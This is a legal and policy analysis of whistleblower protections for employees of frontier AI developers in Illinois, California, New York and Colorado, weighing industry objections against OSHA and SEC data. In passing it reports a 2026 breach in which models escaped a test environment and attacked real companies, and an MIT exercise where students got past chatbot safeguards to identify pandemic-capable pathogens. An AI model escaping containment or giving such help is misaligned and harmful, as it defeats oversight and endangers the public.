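Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. So employees will have fewer violations of the act to report during 2027. They could report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, for example, but not a failure to follow the framework.

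Section 20 of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follows California's law. A covered employee may report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The belief standard and the thresholds for casualties and damage are the same as California's. Illinois also copied the ban on contracts that prevent disclosure, the notice to covered employees, and the anonymous internal channel at large developers.

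Illinois fixed one of California's omissions by letting covered employees report dangers to the state's emergency management agency, which also receives the companies' incident reports. They can also report to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

In other respects section 20 is narrower than California's version. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, while California's whistleblower chapter covers any foundation model. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights only if death or bodily injury results. An engineer who guards the weights therefore has a weaker argument that she is a covered employee than she would in California, where a theft that causes only loss of property also counts.

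The bigger weakness is enforcement. The act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but retaliation is not among the violations that carry them. The act also states that it creates no private right of action, so it does not itself give anyone the right to sue. It has no equivalent of SB 53's provisions on the burden of proof, early injunctions and attorney's fees. An employee relying only on section 20 would have no obvious way to enforce the right it grants.

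The act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from public records requests any covered employee's report "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. Section 30 says only that the act's duties add to those in other laws. A court would probably correct the error, but an employee deciding whether to send the state a confidential account of her employer's model might not want to rely on that.

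### The older Illinois law is much broader

SB 315 leaves intact the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which has protected reports of danger since 1 January 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* extended that act to reports of any practice that an employee believes in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The employee can report the practice to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member, and does not have to tell the employer first.

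The same amendment replaced "reasonable cause to believe" with "good faith belief" throughout the act's main section. Courts usually assume that legislators who change the wording mean to change the law, so an Illinois employee may need only a sincere belief. The National Law Review said the new standard might make claims easier to bring but noted that Illinois courts had not yet had a chance to define it.

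If sincere belief is enough, Illinois's law is closer than California's to the one business groups fear. California's danger provision probably would not protect a report from a safety researcher who is convinced that advanced AI will eventually escape human control but cannot name a test or a dangerous capability. In Illinois, he could argue that he sincerely believed the danger was specific, and that the law does not require him to have been right or even reasonable. His employer would reply that a danger nobody can describe is not specific, whatever he believes. The employer has the better argument, but the wording permits both readings.

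The Whistleblower Act covers contractors unless they meet all three parts of a test for independence. Two of the parts require the worker to be free from the employer's control and to have an established trade or business of her own. A contractor who works full-time in a developer's office would probably count as an employee. A freelance tester with several clients and her own premises might not, although section 740 would cover her in New York.

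The act also provides the remedies that section 20 lacks. An employee can sue for reinstatement, lost pay with interest, legal costs and up to $10,000 in liquidated damages, which she can receive without proving an equivalent loss. If she wins, the court must also award her a $10,000 civil penalty. The Attorney General can also investigate and sue, and a violation is a misdemeanour. The employer has a defence only if it acted "solely" on grounds unrelated to the report. On a literal reading, a company that dismissed a researcher partly for poor work and partly for her report would lose, even if it would have dismissed her for the poor work alone. In California, the company could still win by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway.

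SB 315 amends this general act to bar employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. The clause covers all employees and does not say who must receive the disclosure, so METR suggests that it may protect someone who goes to the press or the public. Neither SB 53 nor section 740 protects such disclosures. But the clause refers to disclosing a violation, whereas the act's main provisions refer to an employee's belief that there was one. A company could argue that an employee who went to a newspaper was protected only if the company had actually broken the law. Going to a government agency would be safer, because a good-faith belief is enough there.

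### The three states compared

The table compares the protection for reports of danger that involve no breach of the law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: section 740 | Illinois: SB 315 | Illinois: Whistleblower Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | Covered employees of frontier developers | Employees, former employees and individual contractors in any industry | Covered employees of frontier developers | Employees and many contractors in any industry |
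| Trigger | Specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | As in California, but from frontier models only | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | None | As in California | None |
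| Belief standard | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable cause | Good faith |
| Recipients | Attorney General, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague with power to act | Supervisor first, with exceptions, then almost any public body | As in California, plus the emergency management agency | Government or law enforcement agency, supervisor, officer or board member |
| Remedies | Injunction, attorney's fees and probably damages; $10,000 penalty uncertain | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs, penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages | None of its own | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs, up to $10,000 in damages and a $10,000 penalty |

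California's law is probably the weakest of the three states' for an employee with a danger to report. Illinois's SB 315 is slightly narrower than California's SB 53, but an Illinois employee who doesn't meet its conditions can still use the state's Whistleblower Act. A private-sector employee in California who doesn't meet SB 53's conditions has no general law that protects reports of danger, though she might still have a claim if she can point to a violation of law or a danger in her own workplace. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, so its law applies to many of the people best placed to notice a dangerous model.

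California's SB 53 is stronger than New York's section 740 in some respects. A covered employee in California can report directly to the government, which a New Yorker often cannot, and the employer faces a heavier burden of proof. SB 53 also regulates contracts and internal reporting channels, which section 740 does not. These advantages matter a good deal to a safety team member who fears a mass-casualty attack, but much less to a colleague outside the team or to anyone worried about a smaller disaster.

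The comparison also makes SB 53 look less novel. New York has applied almost the same phrase as SB 53's "specific and substantial danger" to employers of every kind since 2022, and Illinois has done so since 2025. An AI company with an office in Manhattan or Chicago therefore already had to comply with a broader danger trigger before SB 53 took effect. California's legislators still debated the trigger as a new obligation for AI companies, and business groups objected to the phrase. What California added was to require a catastrophe and cover only employees with certain jobs, both of which reduce the number of reports the law protects.

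The broader laws also spare employees some of the hardest judgements. In New York the evaluator would not have to decide whether her model gives "expert-level" help, whether an attack would cause more than 50 casualties, or whether the model's contribution would be "material". She would still have to show that she could reasonably consider the danger substantial and specific, and her estimate of a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack would be as open to dispute in New York as in California. Removing the thresholds would make employees more certain that a large danger qualifies, but employers would be less certain how small a danger can be and still qualify.

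Other states may follow. In an analysis covering events through June 2026, CSIS reported that frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were at earlier stages and that Michigan's was not close to final approval.

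## The argument that the law invites subjective complaints

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the technology lobbying group TechNet raised the objection in a letter to California legislators in September 2025, days after the last amendments to SB 53. The three trade associations said they would oppose the bill unless legislators changed it further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, reproduces much of the letter.

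In the letter's two paragraphs on whistleblowers, the associations asked for a "brightline threshold" for which activity the law covers. They argued that companies doing research and development try new things in unfamiliar settings, and that people may disagree about what counts as a risk. They quoted the bill's phrase about a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and objected to the "inherently subjective nature of these terms".

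It takes five premises to get from there to the conclusion that the law will burden companies with subjective complaints and should go no further than existing law. The associations state some of them and other critics supply the rest:

- The key terms have no settled meaning. The associations state this.
- Researchers disagree about what is risky. The associations state this too.
- The law will therefore protect mere opinions. The associations imply this, but they write only of "differing interpretations".
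- Protecting opinions burdens companies with lawsuits, leaked secrets and employees whom managers are afraid to discipline. Opponents of a similar bill in Colorado raised the lawsuits. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which sponsored SB 53, said companies worried about trade secrets.
- Existing law has clear lines and is enough. The associations state this and give two statutes as examples.

### Undefined terms

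The first premise is partly right. SB 53 leaves important words such as "material" and "expert-level" undefined. Even the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said at the September hearing that cases of models trying to get children to commit suicide "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The definition excludes one child's death, which is far below the threshold of 50 casualties. But if Wiener was unsure, an employee without a lawyer could easily be unsure too.

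"Inherently subjective" is a stronger charge than "vague", though. Anyone can count casualties after an accident, and for years federal courts have interpreted nearly the same phrase about specific and substantial dangers. It is also odd that the associations object to that phrase, because the phrase was a late amendment that narrowed the bill. They could reply that a condition nobody can apply with confidence narrows a law without making it clearer, which would be a fair criticism of the word "substantial".

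Critics wanted a bright line "so it is clear when a developer's activities should be reported". But SB 53 does not require any employee to report a danger. If it did, vague terms would be unfair, because an employee could be punished for guessing wrong about what she had to report. The danger trigger instead gives her a right to report. Its terms matter to the company only when it takes action against someone who has used that right, so a company that never punishes people for raising safety concerns does not need to know exactly where the line is.

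The associations also relied on the idea of catastrophic risk elsewhere in the letter. Their first complaint was that the bill paid too little attention to smaller developers whose models "pose risks of catastrophic harm", and they asked for a "risk-based framework for all frontier models". That framework would also require somebody to judge which models were risky. The associations might answer that a government department can publish criteria and consult experts before it decides, whereas an employee decides alone and the company learns of her reasoning later. That distinction is fair, but it supports adding official guidance on what the terms mean, which SB 53 does not provide, more than it supports removing the terms.

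### Disagreement among researchers

The committee's own analysis acknowledged "considerable disagreement among experts" about the risk from rogue or deceptive AI, and attributed it partly to a small but growing body of evidence. The breach of Hugging Face in 2026 has since shown that models can escape a test environment and attack real companies, but people can still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

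People who disagree about AI may still agree about what happened in a particular test. The committee described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students tested whether chatbots could help people without specialised training create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour the students had got round the safeguards and identified four candidate pathogens. A sceptic who doubts that the students could have made any of them could read the same transcripts as a colleague who finds the result frightening.

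Scientific disagreement is also a reason to let people report. Once scientists have settled a question, a regulator can write a rule and employees can report breaches of it, but until then the people who ran the tests may be the only ones who know that there is something to argue about. The committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, which says that governments face a dilemma because acting on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. If the law protected only warnings that most researchers accepted, many of those warnings would come too late to be useful.

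A critic could add that in a field this divided, an employee can find a distinguished researcher to support almost any alarm, so a test of whether a reasonable person *could* share her belief may exclude very little. This is a serious problem when the dispute is about probability. The evaluator and her manager, whose estimates of the chance of an attack differ by a factor of 100, could probably each find an expert to defend their figure. It is less of a problem when an employee has only a general fear, because even with an eminent supporter she would still lack the particular model, test and route to harm that make a danger specific.

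### Whether the law protects opinions

SB 53's protection for reports of danger applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. It does not cover a researcher who tells the Attorney General only that his company is moving too fast, however strongly he believes it. The associations wrote that the law requires "an allegation" of danger, which makes it sound as if an allegation were enough.

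The premise is more persuasive as a claim about how managers will behave. Suppose the evaluator's manager receives her memo and has until Friday to decide whether to take her off the project. No court will rule by then on whether her belief was reasonable or the danger specific enough. If he is cautious, he will treat the memo as a protected disclosure, and he will do the same with weaker memos from other people. The law could then affect how companies treat many reports that it does not protect.

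Caution does little harm if the manager only avoids punishing people for their memos, which a company that wants honest test results should probably do anyway. It does more harm if he also puts off a justified dismissal because the employee has recently complained about something.

California's legislators addressed the worry about misuse mainly by limiting who can report a danger. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticizes the resulting law, SB 53, as too narrow because it leaves out most people who work at AI companies and covers only catastrophic risks. The second complaint is accurate for reports of danger, but the law also protects reports of violations.

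### What a report costs the company

Much of the objection's force comes from conflating whether the law protects the employee, whether she is right about the danger, and whether the company has done anything wrong. SB 53 can protect an employee who is mistaken about the danger, and the company is then not liable unless it punishes her. The table assumes that a covered employee reports a danger to the Attorney General and that the company has broken no other rule.

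| The employee's belief | If the company does not punish her | If the company punishes her for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable and correct | No liability under SB 53 | Liable for retaliation |
| Reasonable but mistaken | No liability under SB 53 | Liable for retaliation |
| Unreasonable | No liability under SB 53 | No claim under the danger trigger |

An employee's report does not trigger a penalty by itself. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to certain breaches of the act, so a danger that involves no breach cannot lead to a penalty, even if the employee is right about the danger.

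A report can still have consequences. The Attorney General may ask questions that the company's lawyers and engineers will have to spend time answering. The report could also help the state bring a case under other laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face breach. But the company's liability in such a case would come from what it did, and the state would have to prove that without relying on the employee's opinion.

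Lawsuits by employees are a more direct cost. An employee can sue only over retaliation, but companies dismiss people for many reasons, and some of those people will have made a report first. For example, an engineer with two poor performance reviews might write to the Attorney General the day before her third. If the company then dismisses her, the timing may help her show that the report contributed to the decision. If she does show this, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. It should be able to do so with good records, but if her manager criticized her work only in conversation, it could lose a case it deserved to win.

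That is a real burden, but it predates SB 53. Every employer in California already has the same burden of proof when an employee reports a breach of the law. SB 53 extends it to reports of danger from one group of employees at a handful of companies. Clearer terms would let the company win some cases earlier by showing that the engineer's report did not qualify, but they would not help when the report plainly qualified and the only dispute was why she lost her job.

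On secrecy, the associations' letter mainly objected to the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services, warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them. An employee's report to the Attorney General could contain equally sensitive material. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests and does not protect an employee who goes to the press, but these rules don't stop someone from hacking the Attorney General's files. The associations' demand for strong safeguards is reasonable there, but the state could meet it by improving security, without protecting fewer reports.

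### Whether existing law is enough

The associations called California's existing whistleblower protections "already robust". They argued that everyone understands what these laws cover because they apply to illegal actions, and that a separate standard for one industry would cause confusion. The two examples they gave do not support this argument.

They first cited section 6310 of the Labor Code and correctly described it as protecting workers who report unsafe working conditions or practices. But the section covers only reports of danger in the employee's own job or workplace, so it would not protect the evaluator, who fears for people elsewhere.

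Section 6310 also doesn't require the reported conditions to be illegal. It protects a "bona fide" complaint. In *Hentzel v. Singer Co.* (1982), which involved a man who said his employer had dismissed him for complaining about tobacco smoke at work, the California Court of Appeal held that this covers good-faith complaints about conditions an employee reasonably believes to be unsafe, whether or not they violate a safety standard. Section 6310 therefore protects reports of danger based on reasonable belief, and California employers of every kind have operated under it for decades. The associations cited it as a clear line, but it is the same type of rule as the one they opposed.

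Their second example was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal law that followed the collapse of Enron. They wrongly wrote that it covers reports of safety violations and of "substantial and specific dangers" to the public. The act's main whistleblower provision, section 1514A of title 18 of the US Code, applies chiefly to publicly traded companies. It protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, or a violation of federal law on fraud against shareholders. Another provision makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence, but neither provision covers reports of a danger that breaks no law.

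Sarbanes-Oxley might still protect an AI company's employee if her publicly traded employer had told investors that a model was safe when the company's own tests showed otherwise. She would be reporting that the company deceived investors. The law would not protect her if the company had disclosed the danger and gone ahead with the model.

The phrase that the associations attributed to Sarbanes-Oxley resembles one in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. The mistake is awkward for their argument because three sentences later they called almost the same phrase in SB 53 inherently subjective. If the phrase is clear enough to show that existing law works, it is hard to see why it is too subjective in California law. They could answer that SB 53 adds "resulting from a catastrophic risk", which brings its own uncertainties, but that addition also means fewer reports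 qualify.

A company may also have to argue about whether an employee's belief was reasonable when she reports illegal conduct, because California courts protect employees who are reasonably mistaken about the law. Even if legislators had deleted the danger trigger, SB 53 would still contain the disputed term, because it also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reported such a statement under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, might have to show why she thought the risk was catastrophic.

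The associations are right that existing law protects some AI whistleblowers, and it protects more of them now that developers have statutory duties to breach. But it leaves out employees who have no illegal act to report. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, raised this gap with Colorado legislators in 2025 and contrasted AI with the more heavily regulated chemical industry, according to Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies*. *Written Testimony of Michelle Nie In Support of House Bill 25-1212* (2025) raised it with the same committee. Sayidali and colleagues still pointed to it in August 2026, after three states had passed frontier AI laws.

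Legislators could give employees clearer lines by outlawing more kinds of dangerous conduct. Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, argues in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) that legislators should not rely on individuals in place of regulating the technology, and that an effective system needs both whistleblower protection and clear rules. With detailed safety standards, more reports would concern violations and fewer would depend on a forecast. In the same letter, the associations asked for longer deadlines, lighter penalties and at least 60 days to correct a breach, but not for such standards.

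### Colorado's broader bill

Business groups had stronger grounds for calling a Colorado bill subjective. Representatives Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, and Matt Soper, a Republican, introduced HB25-1212 in February 2025. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1212* (2025), a worker needed reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities posed a "substantial risk to public safety or security", even if the developer had complied with every law. The first version did not define "substantial" or specify what kind of harm counted. It covered independent contractors and corporate officers as well as employees. It excluded anyone who disclosed information knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for whether it was true.

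On 4 March the House Judiciary Committee added a definition. In the version the Colorado General Assembly published after the hearing, the risk had to be one that a model "could cause or materially enable death, bodily injury, or damage to property". The definition had no casualty threshold, so a substantial risk of one injury was enough, but the bill still did not explain how large a substantial risk was. A worker could have reported a model that was likely to help human criminals shut down a hospital, a case that SB 53's danger trigger does not cover.

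Other parts of the bill were tougher on companies than SB 53. A worker could sue for reinstatement and the greater of lost pay or $10,000. A court could add punitive damages if she proved by clear and convincing evidence that the developer had acted with malice or reckless indifference to her rights. The first version exempted developers from punitive damages if they had made good-faith efforts to comply, but that defence was gone by the time the bill left the committee.

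TechNet, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado Competitive Council and the Colorado Bankers Association all testified against it. So did Michael McReynolds of the Governor's Office of Information Technology, on behalf of Governor Jared Polis's administration. They made these objections, according to Law Week Colorado and TSS Colorado's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado*:

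- Workers could sue for large sums, even over lapses such as a missed monthly update on an investigation. Meghan Dollar of the Chamber preferred an administrative process.
- Colorado would be alone in offering such strong protection, so companies might move their AI work elsewhere.
- The bill was premature, because a state task force was still working on changes to Colorado's existing AI law.
- Its definition of a foundation model was so broad that it could take in many harmless applications.
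- Colorado already had whistleblower protections.

Only Rachel Beck of the Competitive Council came close to making the charge of subjectivity, when she called the right to sue "a pretty punitive remedy for a bill that's written so broadly". Breadth is a different fault from subjectivity, since a law can be broad but clear. Neither news report mentions an opponent asking for a casualty threshold or a definition of "substantial". TSS Colorado reported that the general idea of protecting whistleblowers bothered opponents less than particular provisions and the prospect of Colorado acting alone.

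The objection about foundation models was weaker than it sounded. After the amendments, the bill applied only to developers that had spent at least $20 million on training one model and at least $100 million on training within a 12-month period. The sponsors expected it to cover about ten companies. The warning about lawsuits is harder to assess. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1212* (2025), the official estimate of the bill's cost to the state, predicted a minimal increase in the courts' workload, but it assumed that developers would obey the law.

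Some legislators thought the definition of risk was too narrow. Representative Yara Zokaie wanted it to include financial harm and violations of privacy, and the committee adopted the amendment containing the definition by five votes to four. The sponsors withdrew another amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1212_L.003 House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2025). It would have treated developers as complying if they obeyed an equivalent or stricter law in another state or country. This might have eased fears of conflicting state rules, although no other state had yet enacted a comparable law for AI developers.

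The committee approved the amended bill by seven votes to three, with members of both parties on each side, but the full House never voted on it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the bill's official record, shows that the House repeatedly postponed debate and on 5 May put it off until 9 May. KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) reports that the session was due to end on 7 May, so the last postponement ended the bill's chances. Because there was no vote, there is no recorded reason for the bill's failure. The governor's opposition must have made the bill less attractive to bring forward, and his office had objected mainly to its scope, its damages and the risk of driving companies away.

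Most of the registered opposition came from organisations the bill would probably not have bound. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* (2025) lists Comcast, United Airlines, the bankers' association and several chambers of commerce as opponents. Google, Amazon and Apple were only monitoring the bill, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on the list. Developers may have preferred to let TechNet speak for them, so their absence doesn't show they were content with the bill.

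### What the developers have said

In California, one developer, Anthropic, did take a position, and it disagreed with the trade associations about the same wording. It told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would "provide clear whistleblower protections" covering both breaches of the act and substantial dangers resulting from catastrophic risk, so its description of the protections as clear evidently included the danger trigger.

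Anthropic also had reasons to support the rest of the bill. It wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices the company already followed, and that without such a law competitors might cut back their safety programmes. A company that expected those benefits could have tolerated some loose wording in the whistleblower chapter. Its endorsement is better evidence that a developer can work under the terms than that the terms are precise.

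Nobody at the September hearing argued aloud that the whistleblower terms were subjective. CalChamber's witness, Ronak Daylami, thanked Wiener for his work and referred members to the letter "in the interest of time", and the other associations aligned themselves with her. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice-chair, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. Dixon also asked about people who would ignore the law. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, defended the whistleblower provisions in reply, saying that such people will not identify themselves, so the state needs employees who can come forward. The committee then approved the bill 12 to 1.

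OpenAI moved towards state regulation in 2026. In June it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Two months later it asked California to strengthen SB 53's monitoring rules. OpenAI probably would not have asked for a stronger version of a law it considered unworkable, although supporting a framework does not mean endorsing every clause.

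Developers may find SB 53 easier to accept because its danger trigger covers so few reports. CSIS found that modest state bills reflecting what the industry already did had become law by June 2026, while the most demanding ones had failed to gain support. Colorado's bill would have let any worker at a large developer report a substantial risk of a single injury. Anthropic's support for SB 53 does not show whether it would have supported Colorado's bill.

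## Evidence on unfounded reports and on silence

Business groups predict that SB 53's terms will bring companies too many baseless complaints, while whistleblower advocates predict that the same terms will leave real dangers unreported. Both could be right, and there is very little data from AI companies to test either prediction. Government agencies have published figures on whistleblowers in finance and workplace safety for years, but those figures measure slightly different things, and both sides could easily misread them.

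### Two kinds of error

An unfounded report is a legally protected report of a danger that does not exist. Silence is the opposite error, in which someone inside the company knows about a real danger and nobody reports it.

When a law's terms are clear, legislators usually have to choose between protecting fewer unfounded reports and protecting more reports of real dangers. If California lowered its casualty threshold from 50 to 10, for example, the law would protect more reports of both kinds.

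Unclear terms can increase both unfounded reports and silence, because people read them differently. An evaluator who has good test results and puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 10,000 may keep quiet because she worries that a court would not call such a small risk "material". Her colleague, who is convinced that advanced AI will escape human control but cannot name a test that supports this, may read the same word broadly and write to the Attorney General. In that case, the more cautious employee stays silent even though she has the better evidence.

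An unreported danger can cost far more than an unfounded report. Suppose that an unfounded report takes up $100,000 of staff time at the company and the Attorney General's office, and that an unreported danger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 billion in damage. The expected cost of silence is then $1 million, so California's law would break even at about ten unfounded reports for every real one that led the company to remove the danger. These figures are invented, but with any plausible ones a law could produce mostly unfounded reports and still be worth having.

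### Retaliation complaints

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, also investigates retaliation complaints under about 25 federal statutes, which cover corporate fraud and industries such as nuclear power, railways and aviation. OSHA made 19,003 determinations on such complaints in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. Fiscal year 2023 is still the latest in OSHA's *Data and Statistics*.

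| Outcome, 2018–2023 | All statutes | Workplace safety | Corporate fraud (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found that the complaint had merit | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The parties settled | 24% | 27% | 19% | 27% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 57% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| The employee withdrew it | 16% | 19% | 10% | 11% |
| The case moved to a federal court | 2% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
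| Number of determinations | 19,003 | 12,957 | 803 | 159 |

The pattern is old. Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws* gives a dismissal rate of 58 per cent for 2005 to 2014.

OSHA upheld about one complaint in a hundred, a figure that a business group could cite, but employees also got something in the quarter of cases that settled. Settlements are ambiguous evidence, since an employer may pay to end a weak case cheaply or to avoid losing a strong one.

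A dismissed complaint is not necessarily frivolous, meaning without any arguable basis. Employees have only 30 days to complain under the workplace safety statute, so OSHA can dismiss a strong case filed in the sixth week. It can also dismiss a case because the employer had another good reason for firing the employee, or because the evidence was too thin. Sometimes the investigation was poor. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program* describes an audit by the Labor Department's inspector general, who found that about 80 per cent of investigations in the year to October 2009 had missed at least one essential step. Employees withdrew, or OSHA dismissed, 77 per cent of the complaints from that period. The audit is old, and OSHA may have improved since, but it is a reason not to assume that a dismissed complaint was frivolous.

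A more basic problem with using these figures to judge safety reports is that OSHA decides whether an employer retaliated, not whether the reported hazard was real. Suppose a warehouse worker reports faulty forklift brakes, and her employer later dismisses her for stealing. If she did steal, OSHA will reject her retaliation complaint even though the brakes were faulty. If she did not steal and the employer fired her for speaking up, her complaint could succeed even if a mechanic found nothing wrong with the brakes, because her belief was reasonable. The federal government separates the two matters for its own staff. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), the office investigates retaliation under one programme and receives disclosures of wrongdoing under another.

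The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which California's trade associations cited as a clear law, covers reports of violations, while the workplace safety statute covers complaints about hazards. If complaints about hazards were much more likely to be baseless, one might expect OSHA to dismiss more of them, but it dismissed 54 per cent of the workplace safety cases and 58 per cent of the Sarbanes-Oxley cases. This is weak evidence, since the two laws also differ in their deadlines, remedies and the people who use them, but it does not support the idea that protecting only reports of violations keeps out bad claims.

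OSHA also opens few retaliation cases for a country with more than 100 million private-sector employees. It opened 3,007 in 2018 and 3,243 in 2023, with a peak of 3,448 in 2020. Nuclear workers, who probably have the most in common with AI safety staff, accounted for 31 cases in 2018 and 13 in 2023. But employees can complain of retaliation only after reporting something and being punished for it, so nuclear workers may have made thousands of safety reports that never led to a complaint.

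### Tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counts the reports it receives. It accepts tips about violations of securities law from anyone, including people who have never worked for the company they accuse. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 whistleblower tips for the year. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the SEC received about 11,000 in each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, and about 15,000 in 2025. Orrick (2026) gives a total of 53,753 for 2025, which also includes complaints and referrals from outside the whistleblower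 programme.

Very few tips lead to a payment. The SEC made awards to 48 people in fiscal 2025, fewer than 2 for every 1,000 tips it received that year. In fiscal 2026, it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*).

The other 99.8 per cent of tips were not necessarily false. An award usually comes years after the tip, so the 48 awards and the 27,000 tips mostly concern different cases. A true tip earns no award if the sanctions are below $1 million, if the SEC already had the information, or if its staff never used it. The SEC also lacks the capacity to act on most of its tips, even if every one were accurate. It filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026).

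In fiscal 2025 the SEC barred five people from its whistleblower programme for repeatedly filing award claims that were frivolous or had no plausible connection to the case. But those claims were requests for money, and the SEC does not publish a figure for frivolous tips.

Business groups are right that a reporting system can attract a huge number of reports of little use, and that somebody has to read them. But under securities law a report must concern a violation, so vague language about danger cannot be the cause. More likely causes are that anyone can submit a report and that they may be rewarded for it. SB 53, by contrast, protects only covered employees of a handful of companies and pays them nothing.

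A large number of false tips may not matter much to the companies they accuse. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, argue that the success rate of false tips is what matters. If regulators regularly fined innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the law, because they would expect a fine either way. A false tip that an official reads and dismisses doesn't have this effect, but it does take up the official's time. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year.

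### Internal hotlines and New York's wider law

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports from a firm that runs internal hotlines for American public companies. They found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines afterwards.

Hotlines may have let these companies fix problems before anyone sued. Or well-run companies may have had both more trusting employees and fewer problems, in which case the reports did not prevent anything. Either way, the result is evidence against using the number of reports as a measure of harm to the company. It also supports SB 53's requirement for an internal channel, though most hotline reports concern everyday matters such as harassment or expenses, which an investigator can check.

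New York's 2022 amendment extended protection in every industry to reports of lawful dangers, so comparing lawsuits before and after it could help show whether such protection invites unfounded reports. The comparison would need care because the amendment also covered former employees and contractors for the first time, lengthened the time limit for suing from one year to two, and allowed punitive damages. Each of these changes could increase lawsuits even if nobody made more reports of danger. A rise could also mean that employers were punishing more people whose reports were sound.

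### Thirty known whistleblowers

Neither OSHA's figures nor the SEC's show why people come forward. Beri, of the University of Oxford, and Baker, of the research organisation RAND, studied individual cases to find out. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, recording 58 items of information from interviews, news reports and academic work. They give many results as ranges because the sources were not always conclusive.

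At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least ten also bore a grudge, and eight had a financial motive. Whistleblowers like to present themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case before judging motives. An employee with a grudge can still be right about the facts, so the grudges matter less than an employer might think.

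Fifteen of the 30 whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 25 eventually told someone outside. This suggests that employers often have a chance to respond before a report reaches the government, even where the law does not require employees to report internally first. At least 20 people made their first report within a year of discovering the problem.

Between 17 and 20 of them suffered retaliation, most often harassment, and between six and nine unjustly lost their jobs. Four received death threats.

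The sample cannot show how many reports are unfounded because, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, it includes only whistleblowers who succeeded. People whose allegations failed do not appear on lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample would contain almost no unfounded reports even if nine out of ten reports in the world were baseless. For the same reason, the finding that at least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers in the sample fully understood the wrongdoing does not prove that whistleblowers in general are well informed.

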